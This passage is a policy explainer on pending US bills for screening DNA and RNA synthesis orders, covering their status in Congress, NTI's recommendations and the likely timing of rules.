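Neither S. 3741 nor its House counterpart, H.R. 10197, had become law by the elections. The House bill dates from 31 August 2026 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Its official purpose is to improve the security of DNA and RNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. NTI describes both bills as bipartisan and thinks each has strengths.

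H.R. 3029, which the House passed in July 2026, has advanced further than any other DNA screening bill, but it would not regulate anyone. It would have NIST bring together companies, universities and non-profit organisations to write voluntary standards, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. In the House floor debate, a supporter stressed that the bill "does not create a new regulatory regime". The standards could still be useful, since NIST would need them to enforce a mandate.

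Mehta and Hopkins blame partisan conflict and disputes between committees for the slow progress, and note that Congress has been passing fewer bills than ever. Their table of American screening policies since 2006 lists many federal bills, letters and reports, but the only statute is a 2022 California law on purchases by the state's public universities. A federal law would be harder to undo than an executive policy, because a later president who disliked it would have to either persuade Congress to repeal it or settle for enforcing it half-heartedly.

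Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Legis1 reported that members of the House biotechnology caucus had said they would not push new legislation before the end of the year. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills that would make screening mandatory, and wants Congress to pass the merged bill early in the new session. It also wants that bill to cover sales to foreign customers and to let NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences. If Congress passed such a bill in March 2027, Commerce's rules would be due in March 2028, five months after the White House policy takes full effect.

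The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills, so they can change the text without a formal amendment. Experts who want a record-keeping requirement or a firmer provision on split orders can send the sponsors' staff exact wording now.
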